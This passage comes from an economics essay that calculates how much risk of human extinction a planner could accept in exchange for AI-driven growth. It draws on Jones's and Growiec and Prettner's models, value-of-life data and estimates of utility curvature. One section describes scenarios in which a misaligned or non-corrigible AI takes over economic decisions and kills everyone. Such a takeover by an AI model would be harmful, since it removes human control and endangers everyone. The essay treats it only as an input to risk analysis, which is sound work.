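Only the Taiwanese estimates reach γ = 2. This is awkward for anyone who, like Jones, takes v from the VSL literature and γ from elsewhere. Taken at face value, the American studies would justify a planner in accepting a risk of about one in five or more for a tenfold rise in consumption, even if a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

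One reply is that the low elasticities reflect measurement error. Studies measure danger differently and cover different people, so comparing their VSLs mixes the effect of income with the effect of method. One year's pay is also a noisy measure of a worker's lifetime income, and this noise pulls the estimated elasticity towards zero. The higher estimates do tend to come from studies that follow workers or countries over time. But other things also change over four decades, including safety laws, unions and compensation for injured workers, and any of these changes could be mistaken for an effect of income.

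The model may also be too simple. Evans and Smith (2010), in *Measuring how risk tradeoffs adjust with income*, argue that people respond to a change in income partly by changing how much they work, and that allowing for this removes some of the conflict. Alternatively, the γ that explains how people invest may describe a different attitude from the one that determines how much consumption they would give up for safety. A high γ could then still be right for financial decisions, but it would be unclear which attitude a planner should use for decisions about extinction.

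Alternatively, curvature may fall as people get richer. Kniesner and colleagues found a drop from 2.24 to 1.23, much larger than any change in 1/v could produce within a sample of American workers, so a constant γ does not fit their results. If the pattern continued at higher incomes, the gains from AI would be larger than a constant γ fitted to the average worker suggests.

The rising share of income spent on health, which Hall and Jones set out to explain, points the other way, since we would expect it if people valued life more relative to consumption as they grew richer. Insurance and expensive new treatments could also have raised the share, so this is weaker evidence than a direct estimate. The VSL studies support at most a γ somewhat above 1, with a wide margin on both sides.

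The agencies' own figures can't settle how the value of a statistical life (VSL) changes with income. The Department of Transportation's VSL rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, but the department calculates the increase from prices and real incomes and does not measure VSL afresh each year. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* assumes that VSL rises in proportion to real income (an elasticity of 1).

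### Stretching a small private risk to cover extinction

A logger's extra risk of death may be 1 in 10,000 a year. The AI gamble may carry a risk of 1 in 10, which is exactly a thousand times as bad under expected utility theory. Wage studies can't show whether people would judge it that way, because almost nobody accepts a 1 in 10 chance of dying in exchange for higher pay.

Multiplying the VSL by the risk gives impossible answers when the risk is large. With v = 6, it implies that a person would permanently give up 6 percent of their consumption to escape a 1 percent risk of immediate death, 60 percent to escape a 10 percent risk and 300 percent to escape a 50 percent risk. The full utility function avoids this. At γ = 2, the same person would give up 5.7, 37.5 and 75 percent. But the last two answers depend on how bad it is to live on much less than today, which the VSL doesn't measure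 because it is a slope at today's consumption.

Extinction would also kill everyone, whereas a worker who takes a dangerous job puts a price on one life and expects family, colleagues and country to carry on if they die. Jones's planner adds up that price over everyone, so a one-in-ten chance of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. If the planner instead treats the end of humanity as an additional loss, as big as the utility that everyone alive enjoys today, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 14.3 to 7.7 percent, the same as if v had doubled.

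The people who would share the risk also disagree about how much of it to accept. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a 29 percent risk for infinite consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept 7 percent. Under log utility the gap is much smaller, and they would accept 30 and 26 percent for a tenfold rise. Workers can choose safer or more dangerous jobs depending on how they feel about risk, but everyone faces the same chance of extinction. Using a VSL for the average American therefore obscures a conflict, which grows with γ, between people who have much to gain from growth and people who already have most of what consumption can give them.

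### What it would be worth paying for safer AI

The VSL is more reliable for deciding how much to spend on reducing a small risk. Jones's 2025 paper assumes that someone will build advanced AI and estimates how much the United States should spend to make it less dangerous. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. The spending would protect all the years a person has left, so it makes sense to spread it out. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be justified.

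He compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of people and cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society should be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44 percent. Covid shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when the risk of death is well below 1 percent, although Covid was already killing people and the danger from AI is a forecast.

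What someone would pay to remove a risk is only an upper limit on what it makes sense to spend, since the spending may not work. Jones writes the best share of income to spend, s, as

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. He suggests 0.01 as a cautious value. Multiplying this by the 1 percent risk and by the value of a remaining life, about 180 years of consumption, gives 1.8 percent for the right-hand side. His fuller model assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. This falls to 8.3 percent if either the VSL is $5 million or the risk is 0.5 percent. These results ignore future generations.

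The value of life is the best measured of the three inputs. Nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, and Jones finds that when the risk is low and spending is ineffective, the best amount to spend can be zero. Curvature matters much less here than in the gamble over growth, because the money comes out of consumption at today's level, where v already sets the exchange rate between consumption and life. A high γ makes the gamble less attractive because becoming richer adds little, but it also makes a deep cut in consumption more painful, so it slightly reduces what someone would spend on safety when the sums are large.

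Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the methods that US agencies use for road safety. They combine published estimates of the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1 percent. They propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit is $646 billion, and about four fifths of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

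Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. They aim to show that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without caring about the distant future. Their argument uses no utility curve, so it doesn't depend on γ, but it could be challenged over the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement not based on any record of past catastrophes.

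The economist Justin Wolfers brought the question to general readers in September 2026 with his essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* In a follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) argues that Americans should be more comfortable with the possibility that safeguards will cost AI investors trillions of dollars. He thinks the real stakes, explosive growth and human existence, run to quadrillions or quintillions. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. A 1 percent risk to all of them comes to $33 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

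Counting both sides in dollars, however, would favour the gamble. A tenfold rise in consumption gives each person an extra nine years' worth of today's consumption every year, while a year of life is worth only six. A planner counting this way should accept up to a 60 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 2, the extra consumption adds only as much utility as 0.9 of a year's consumption at today's marginal value, so the tolerable risk falls to 13 percent.

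## What the AI growth and extinction models calculate

In the one-off gamble, the prize is fixed and society decides only whether to accept. Someone in charge of a powerful AI could also decide how long to run it, and its benefits would arrive over decades. Jones models each of these complications, and Growiec and Prettner analyze scenarios in which AI takes over the economy's main decisions. In all of these models, tolerance for risk falls steeply as γ rises. At γ = 2, however, Jones's planner accepts thousands of times as much risk as Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because the two papers make different assumptions about how good life is today.

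### How long to leave a dangerous AI running

In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of running an AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. The planner chooses the number of years in advance, and the model then applies all the growth and risk at once, as in the one-off gamble.

Suppose the AI has already raised consumption to c. Running it for another year raises consumption by a further fraction g, which adds g · c · u′(c) to each person's yearly utility. The same year brings a probability δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ · u(c). The planner should carry on while the gain exceeds the cost. Dividing both sides by c · u′(c) turns the cost into δ times the value of a year of life, so the planner stops at the consumption level c* where

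v(c*) = g/δ.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, g/δ is 10. The planner therefore switches the AI off once v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, reaches ten, up from six today. Under log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must increase 55-fold to raise v from six to ten. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, and a 57 percent increase in consumption is enough. Jones reports the cases γ = 1, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 follows from the same rule.

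| γ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and Americans are roughly 50 times as rich as people in the poorest countries. The log-utility planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a gain of about that size. The general press reported the one-in-three figure when Jones joined the AI company Anthropic in mid-2026. One such article, *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* (Коваленко, 2026), left out his results for higher γ.

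This planner would choose to run a 33 percent risk of extinction, but would accept up to 40 percent if the 55-fold rise in consumption were an all-or-nothing choice. They stop at 33 percent because the benefit of the fortieth year of AI about equals the harm from the extinction risk it adds, while in earlier years the benefit was greater.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, which is the 10 percent growth rate divided by 6, today's value of a year of life. Whether to start the AI depends only on growth, risk and today's value of life when γ is 1 or more, so curvature affects only when the planner stops it.

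Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and the log-utility result is very sensitive to them. At a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, the planner would run the AI for under seven years instead of 40, and the total risk would fall from 33 to about 10 percent. The growth rate matters just as much. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks machines can't yet do hold back the whole economy, like weak links in a chain. He thinks growth might eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all of these tasks, though it can exceed 10 percent in some models. At exactly 5 percent growth, planners with γ of 1, 2 and 3 would all leave the AI off even if the yearly risk were 1 percent.

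Under log utility, making the AI safer raises the total risk the planner accepts, because the planner runs the AI for longer to get more growth. If the yearly risk falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, becomes more than a million times as rich, and takes a total risk of 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63 percent.

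At γ = 2, halving the yearly risk lengthens the AI's use from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk rises only from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. Under the stopping rule, the total risk depends only on the ratio g/δ, and with v = 6 today, a planner with γ = 2 never accepts more than about 5.4 percent, whatever that ratio is. The limit is 9.7 percent at γ = 1.5 and 2.9 percent at γ = 3. So if γ is 2 or more, the total risk the planner chooses is small even if the estimates of growth and yearly risk are both wrong.

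When γ is below 1, the stopping rule may never apply. At γ = 0.5, a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, and its value falls towards two as people get richer, so it never reaches the ten years at which the planner would stop. The planner therefore leaves the AI on forever, even though this makes extinction certain.

### Taking the risk once

Jones's richer model drops the choice of how long to run the AI and tracks growth over time. If the planner adopts the AI, everyone dies immediately with probability p. Otherwise, consumption grows at 10 percent a year or, in the singularity case, becomes infinite at once. If the planner declines, consumption grows at 2 percent a year. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year and discounts later years at 2 percent. Half of that rate is ordinary mortality, which Jones sets at 1 percent a year, and the other half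 is impatience minus an allowance for births.

For γ above 1, total utility per person alive today is easiest to see as the value of living at the utility ceiling forever, minus the shortfall while consumption is still growing. If today's consumption is 1, r is the discount rate and ū the ceiling, then

W(g) = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1) · (r + (γ − 1) · g)].

At γ = 2, life at the ceiling of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350 years of today's consumption. The shortfall from that ceiling is 25 years with ordinary growth and 8.3 with AI growth, so the first future is worth 325 years and the second 341.7. The tolerable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. A singularity removes the shortfall, which raises the tolerable risk to the earlier figure of 7.1 percent.

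The next table gives Jones's results and adds the case of γ = 1.5, which he omits but his equation covers. The two right-hand columns assume that AI also halves mortality.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

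Jones compares near-log utility with γ = 2 and omits the values in between, so the results don't show that most of the fall in tolerable risk happens before γ reaches 1.5. With 10 percent growth, the tolerable risk drops by 25 percentage points as γ rises from 1.01 to 1.5, and by only 5 more as it rises to 2. At γ = 1.3, about the value implied by the average worker in Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak's wage data, the tolerable risk is 15 percent. Deciding whether to take a 10 percent risk therefore requires an estimate of γ good enough to tell 1.3 from 1.7, but not 2 from 3.

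With slower growth, the tolerable risk is lower, but it still falls as γ rises. If AI raises growth to 5 percent a year instead of 10, the same equation gives a tolerable risk of about 18 percent under log utility, 6 percent at γ = 1.5 and 3 percent at γ = 2. This planner still accepts some risk, unlike the one who chooses a running time, because the danger comes only once and the growth continues forever.

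### When AI also makes people live longer

Jones finds less reason for caution at high γ if AI also extends lives, because longer lives do not run into diminishing returns as consumption does. He supposes that AI cuts yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10 percent growth, the tolerable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 27 percent at γ = 3.

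Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. Lower mortality reduces the overall discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which increases the discounted amount of future life by a third. A planner should accept an extinction risk of up to one in four for that gain. Curvature doesn't enter that calculation, so the two right-hand columns of the table vary little once γ is above 1.

Greater concern for future generations makes the effect much larger. Jones lowers the discount rate to 0.55 percent without the AI and 0.05 percent with it, where the difference reflects the fall in mortality. The discounted future then contains eleven times as much life with the AI as without it, and the planner accepts a risk of 91 percent whether γ is 2 or 3. Without the fall in mortality, the same concern for future generations would reduce the tolerable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 to 3.1 percent.

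Part of the increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. To show that this growth isn't essential, he gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed span, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling the span then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. The population still ends up twice as large, so the example depends on counting additional years of life, including those of people not yet born, at full value. It also assumes that society could get the longer lives only by taking the risk.

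### Growiec and Prettner's stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner study a wider range of disasters. In their scenarios, AI takes over the decisions that run the economy, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold back growth. If the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing, everyone dies at once. If its goals are good at first but it is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct them, everyone may die later. If it is aligned and corrigible, people survive and enjoy very fast growth. The figures below come from the April 2026 version of the paper, which has since appeared in *Economic Modelling*, according to Growiec's list of publications.

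Their calculation for immediate extinction is the closest match to Jones's one-time risk. They compare a world that grows at 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover with one that grows at 5 to 40 percent a year if it survives. They use four values of γ, from 0.7 to 2, and discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, they find the following tolerable risks.

| γ | 5% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
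|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 8.7% | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.001% |

The paper's discussion of the result for γ = 1.5 and 30 percent growth gives it as 0.0028 percent, but the table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent. A later passage uses the table's figure.

At γ = 1, these answers are similar to Jones's. At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk of extinction, while theirs accepts less than a thousandth of 1 percent, nearly 6,000 times less. Their discount rate and baseline growth differ slightly from his, but not enough to explain the gap.

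### Two ways to fix the level of utility

The gap comes from the height of the utility curve, which Jones fits to the value of a statistical life and Growiec and Prettner fix by setting utility to zero at subsistence. Subsistence is one unit of consumption in their model, so the value of a year of life depends on C, today's consumption in those units:

v = log C when γ = 1,

v = (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1) otherwise.

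The reported results imply that C is about 47,000. Under log utility, a future in which consumption starts at C and grows at rate g is worth (log C)/r + g/r². At a discount rate of 3 percent, growth adds 19.4 to the total at 1.75 percent a year without AI and 333.3 at 30 percent with it, so AI adds 313.9. The tolerable risk is this gain divided by the total value of the AI future. The reported risk is 0.4536, so the total is 313.9/0.4536, or 692.0. Subtracting 333.3 leaves 358.7 for (log C)/r, which makes log C about 10.76. The same C reproduces the reported results at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

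A year of life is therefore worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. With Jones's figures of $40,000 a year in consumption and 40 remaining years of life, these ratios imply values of a statistical life of $17 million, $690 million and $75 billion. The log-utility (γ = 1) value isn't far above the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. The other two are far above any estimate from studies of wages or purchases.

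The example of a logger who faces an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying in one year shows what $75 billion means for one person. At γ = 2 and v = 47,000, the logger would give up more than 80 percent of their consumption for the rest of their life to avoid that one year's risk. With v = 6, they would give up 0.06 percent.

The unit of consumption also looks much too small for subsistence. If the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, one unit is less than a dollar a year, which nobody can live on. Raising subsistence to one hundredth of today's consumption, or $400 a year, would reduce v at γ = 2 from 47,000 to 99.

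Jones's method has the opposite weakness, since at γ = 2 it makes utility negative for much of the world's population. Each method gives implausible answers far from the point where it fixes the curve. In the AI gamble, people in rich countries risk life at today's level of consumption for a chance to consume more. A curve fitted to the value of life at that level is therefore the better guide, at least for them.

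### The same gamble with a year of life worth six years of consumption

The following recalculation appears in neither paper. It keeps Growiec and Prettner's 3 percent discount rate, 1.75 percent baseline growth and 30 percent AI growth, and changes only the value of life, which it sets to Jones's v = 6.

At γ = 2, utility has a ceiling of 7, and living at that ceiling forever is worth 7/0.03, or 233.3. The shortfall from that value is 1/(0.03 + 0.0175), or 21.1, with ordinary growth and 1/(0.03 + 0.30), or 3.0, with AI growth. The future is therefore worth 212.3 with ordinary growth and 230.3 with AI growth, so the tolerable risk is 1 − 212.3/230.3, or 7.8 percent.

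At γ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling of 8, which is worth 266.7. Subtracting the shortfalls of 51.6 without AI and 11.1 with it leaves futures worth 215.1 and 255.6, so the tolerable risk is 15.8 percent. Log utility has no ceiling, so the calculation adds the gains from growth to a starting value of 6/0.03, or 200. The futures are then worth 219.4 without AI and 533.3 with it, and the tolerable risk is 58.9 percent.

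| γ | v implied by Growiec and Prettner | Their tolerable risk | Recalculated, subsistence at 1/100 of today's consumption | Recalculated, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 64% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% |

The two papers agree closely when they use the same value of life. At γ = 2, the recalculated tolerable risk is 7.8 percent, compared with Jones's 4.9 percent, and the remaining assumptions account for the difference. Raising AI growth from 10 to 30 percent in Jones's model increases the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 6.3 percent. Also raising the discount rate from 2 to 3 percent increases it to 7.4 percent, and then lowering baseline growth from 2 to 1.75 percent increases it to 7.8 percent.

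Under log utility (γ = 1), the consumption level at which utility is set to zero matters little because v rises slowly with consumption. Setting that level at a dollar a year instead of $400 adds about 6 to v when γ = 1, but multiplies v by more than 400 when γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner's tables therefore exaggerate the effect of curvature. As γ rises from 1 to 2 down a column, v also rises from 11 to 47,000, and most of the fall in tolerance comes from the rise in v.

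Growiec and Prettner also calculate the shortest delay between an AI takeover and certain extinction at which the planner would still choose the takeover over ordinary growth. With 3 percent discounting and 30 percent growth, that delay is 42 years at γ = 1, 196 years at γ = 1.5 and 379 years at γ = 2. The same adjustment, v = 6, shortens these delays to about 34, 63 and 85 years. A planner with γ = 2 would then accept human extinction within a long human lifetime in exchange for the growth before it. Much of that willingness comes from the discount rate, since at 3 percent a year, anything 85 years away counts for less than a twelfth of its full value.

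In another scenario, an AI behaves well for 50 years and then kills everyone if it turns out not to be corrigible. At γ = 2, the planner rejects this AI at every growth and discount rate tested, however small the chance of that later failure, because the scenario also includes a fixed 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction. That chance alone is more than the planner would accept in any of the γ = 2 cases. With v = 6, 3 percent discounting and 30 percent growth, the planner would accept up to about a 35 percent chance of extinction after 50 years.

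In the last set of calculations, the yearly risk rises with consumption. When it levels off at a maximum, the planner with γ = 1.5 accepts the risk only if that maximum is no more than about 0.009 percent a year, again with 3 percent discounting and 30 percent growth. With v = 6, the limit would be about 0.5 percent a year.

### What it takes to get close to zero

With v = 6, the tolerable risk is much smaller when γ is 1.5 or 2 than under log utility, but it is not negligible. Reducing it to a fraction of a percent requires a further change in assumptions, and any of several changes would be enough.

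One is a very high value of life. At γ = 2, with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates, a tolerable risk of 1 percent requires a v of about 53. That implies a value of a statistical life of about $85 million, six times the Department of Transportation's figure. For a tolerable risk of 0.1 percent, v would have to be about 540. A planner might defend such numbers by valuing humanity's survival at more than the sum of individual lives, but could not derive them from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs.

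A lower discount rate also reduces the tolerable risk when γ is above 1. With v = 6 and γ = 2, cutting the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent a year reduces the tolerable risk from 7.8 to 1.4 percent. A tolerable risk of 0.1 percent would require a discount rate of about 0.013 percent a year, which means valuing people born 1,000 years from now nearly as much as people alive today.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this at γ = 1, where the tolerable risk for 30 percent growth rises from 45 to 88 percent as the discount rate falls from 3 to 0.2 percent. But at γ = 1.5, the tolerable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent over the same range. Utility has no ceiling at γ = 1, so the gap in utility between fast and slow growth keeps widening and a patient planner has more to gain. At γ = 1.5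 there is a ceiling, and slow growth eventually closes the gap.

Raising the curvature γ lowers the tolerable risk less than one might expect. With v = 6 and 3 percent discounting, the tolerable risk for 30 percent growth is still about 1 percent at γ = 5, and it falls to the 0.28 percent that Growiec and Prettner report at γ = 1.5 only when γ reaches about 10. Moderate changes in several parameters can have a similar effect to an extreme value of one. At γ = 3 and a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the tolerable risk is 0.4 percent even with v = 6.

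These differences affect how a planner should respond to actual forecasts. Growiec and Prettner cite users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who put AI's contribution to the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percentage points, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it at about 10. They also report figures of 10 to 25 percent from the heads of leading AI companies. If the tolerable risk is 0.28 percent, a planner should refuse the gamble on any of these forecasts. With v = 6, a planner with γ = 2 would accept the gamble on the Metaculus figure and refuse it on Ord's, while a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept it on both. But the forecasts include the chance that nobody builds such an AI, so the risk from building it would be higher, and even the planner with γ = 1.5 might have to refuse.

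## What the evidence says about the size of γ

On Jones's figures, a planner offered 10 percent growth would take a one-in-ten risk of extinction if γ were 1.3 but refuse it if γ were 1.7. Published estimates of γ range from below 1 to above 10. Economists can't observe utility, so they infer γ from decisions that should depend on how fast marginal utility falls, such as how long to work or how much insurance to buy. Estimates from studies of work and happiness mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.3, while those from studies of insurance and investment tend to be 2 or more.

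### How people respond to higher wages

A pay rise makes work more attractive because each hour buys more, but it also makes people richer, so an extra dollar is worth less to them. For someone who lives on wages alone, a 1 percent rise changes the utility of an extra hour's pay by 1 − γ percent. At γ = 3, that utility would fall by 2 percent, and people should respond to a raise by working much less.

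Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, collected 33 sets of estimates of how work responds to wages and to unearned income, and calculated the γ that each implied. The average was 0.71, and the values ranged from 0.15 to 1.78.

Unearned income raises the upper limit on γ slightly. In the United States it is about half as large as labour income, so a 1 percent wage rise increases total income by only two thirds of a percent. If hours stayed the same, γ would be 1.5. Hours have fallen over the past century as wages rose, which implies a somewhat higher γ than most of the other studies, but still below 2.

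The estimates would be too low if consumption were worth more to people while they are working, for instance because they need a car and buy lunch out. They might then keep working after a raise even though marginal utility falls quickly. To gauge this effect, Chetty looked at people who lose their jobs. Their consumption falls by less than 10 percent, partly because they are short of money. He allowed for a 15 percent effect, which raised the average γ to 0.97. With this allowance and the steepest fall in hours that he considers, his formula gives about 2.6, so γ could exceed his upper limit of 2.

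One objection is that many workers cannot choose their hours freely. Chetty replies that this should weaken the response of hours to wages and to unearned income alike, and γ depends on the ratio of the two responses. He attributes the much higher estimates from insurance and share prices to people disliking risk for some reason other than diminishing marginal utility. If he is right, those estimates overstate how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

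### Income and life satisfaction

In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) estimated γ from people's reports of how happy or satisfied they were, rather than from their choices. They used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that each answer equals the person's true utility plus noise, and looked for the γ at which income best predicted the answers, after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and employment. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). In the American survey, doubling an average income was associated with about half a point more happiness on a ten-point scale.

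Happy people may earn more because they are happy. In the two surveys that followed the same people year after year, in Germany and Britain, the relationship between changes in income and changes in satisfaction had a similar shape.

A harder problem is that a step from 8 to 9 on the happiness scale may not represent the same gain in happiness as a step from 3 to 4. When experimenters asked people to rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, the ratings rose too slowly for the longer noises. If people compress the top of the happiness scale in the same way, estimates of γ will be too high. Layard and colleagues found signs of this, since happier people's answers had less unexplained variation from year to year. Correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24, but the correction assumes that unexplained changes in true happiness are equally large for everyone, which nobody can check. The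 scale also stops at ten, so someone who already answers ten cannot report becoming happier, and we cannot use surveys like these to tell whether utility has a ceiling.

### Reading γ from the tax schedule

In 1848 John Stuart Mill wrote that equal taxation means equal sacrifice. If a government sets income tax so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility, we can infer the γ it assumes from its tax rates.

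Suppose a country exempts the first $10,000 of income and takes 30 percent of the rest. Someone who earns $40,000 pays $9,000 and keeps $31,000. Now compare them with someone who earns one dollar more. Without the tax, the extra dollar would be worth u′(40,000). With the tax, the second person keeps only 70 cents of it, but those cents are worth more because they come on top of $31,000. The two people make the same sacrifice only if

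u′(40,000) = 0.70 · u′(31,000).

Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so this becomes

(31,000 / 40,000)^γ = 0.70,

γ = log 0.70 / log 0.775 = 1.40.

The general formula for γ is log(1 − marginal tax rate) divided by log(1 − average tax rate). In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) applied it to British tax data from 2000 to 2010. They got 1.27 when they weighted every earnings bracket equally and 1.52 when they weighted each bracket by its number of taxpayers. For a worker on the average production wage, γ averaged 1.45 between 1948 and 2007. They also cite David Evans's estimates for 20 rich countries, which range from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria.

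The close agreement between countries is weaker evidence than it looks. A flat tax on all income gives a γ of exactly 1, whatever people's utility is like, because its marginal and average rates are equal. Any progressive tax gives a γ above 1, because its marginal rate is higher than its average rate. The imaginary schedule above implies a γ of 2.2 for someone who earns $20,000 and 1.1 for someone who earns $100,000, so no single γ makes it a system of equal sacrifice. Legislators also care about revenue, votes and incentives to work. The method measures a political compromise about inequality, and only someone who accepts Mill's principle has reason to treat the result as a fact about utility.

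### Saving, insurance and investment

High interest rates reward people for spending less now and more later. The higher γ is, the more they want steady consumption and the less they respond. If the real interest rate rises by one percentage point, consumption growth should rise by 1/γ points. In British data from 1975 to 2011, Groom and Maddison found a response of 0.63 points, which implies a γ of 1.58 (confidence interval 1.18 to 1.99). In Tomas Havranek's review of studies from many countries, the average response is about a third of a point, which would make γ about 3.

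These figures depend on the assumption that people can borrow and save as much as they like at the going interest rate. Someone who has no savings and cannot get a loan will not respond to interest rates, whatever their γ. Taking the inverse of the measured response also magnifies small errors. A response of 0.5 gives a γ of 2, but 0.1 gives 10 and 0.02 gives 50. If chance pushes the measured response just below zero, γ comes out large and negative.

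Insurance costs more than it pays out on average, so buying it makes sense only for people who dislike risk. In the model that Groom and Maddison use, a household insures a share 1 − λ/γ of its wealth, where λ is the percentage by which premiums exceed claims. If premiums are 50 percent higher than claims, a household with γ = 1 insures half of its wealth and one with γ = 2.19 insures 77 percent. Groom and Maddison estimate the second value from British insurance claims and national wealth. Their regression has only ten observations and assumes that the chance of a loss never changes.

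Other risky choices imply very different values of γ. Layard and colleagues cite one study in which game-show contestants were almost indifferent to risk and another in which insurance purchases implied a γ above 10. A 2014 review by the economist Jean-François Outreville, summarised in Healthcare Economist's *What would you prefer* (2022), also found much higher values from insurance and financial decisions than from surveys and game shows.

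A γ of 10 is hard to believe as a description of utility. Someone with that γ would turn down a gamble for unlimited riches if it carried more than a 1 in 512 chance of halving their current consumption. People who pay too much for insurance against small losses may be misjudging the odds or avoiding regret. Their choices can be useful evidence about behaviour in insurance markets without being much evidence about the value of becoming ten times richer.

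Most of these methods also assume the shape of the curve in advance. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) avoids this by deriving upper and lower limits on risk aversion from choices between assets that pay out in different circumstances, without assuming that risk aversion rises or falls with wealth. The method needs data on such choices, which are common in laboratories but rare outside them.

Economists have also estimated γ from the demand for food. This method gives a low γ when food spending rises only slowly with income compared with how strongly it responds to prices. Groom and Maddison's British estimate was 3.57, but its standard error of 2.19 makes it consistent with almost any proposed value.

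### Combining the estimates

Groom and Maddison averaged their results with the British part of the happiness research and got 1.53, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. The estimates from the different methods did not differ by more than chance could explain, and they argue that γ may after all be the same for risk, time and inequality. The interval is narrow mostly because of the tax estimate, which has about 85 percent of the weight in the average. Its standard error is small because one line fits the tax schedule well, but it doesn't include any uncertainty about whether governments aim for equal sacrifice.

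Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, pooled 1,711 estimates from 158 American and British studies. The average was 1.61, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. They recommend using 1.6 for policy work and checking the results with 1.2 and 2.0. Nearly all the estimates come from saving behaviour, and of those, 14 percent are negative and 26 percent exceed 5. Studies published since 2000 average 1.1, compared with 1.9 for older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant once Acland and Greenberg controlled for other differences between the studies.

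Acland and Greenberg knew that the low income elasticity of the value of a statistical life points to a much smaller γ. They set that evidence aside because they think the model behind it is too simple to capture how people feel about death. Jones uses the same kind of model to set the value of life, so a planner who rejects that model for estimating γ needs another reason to believe that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

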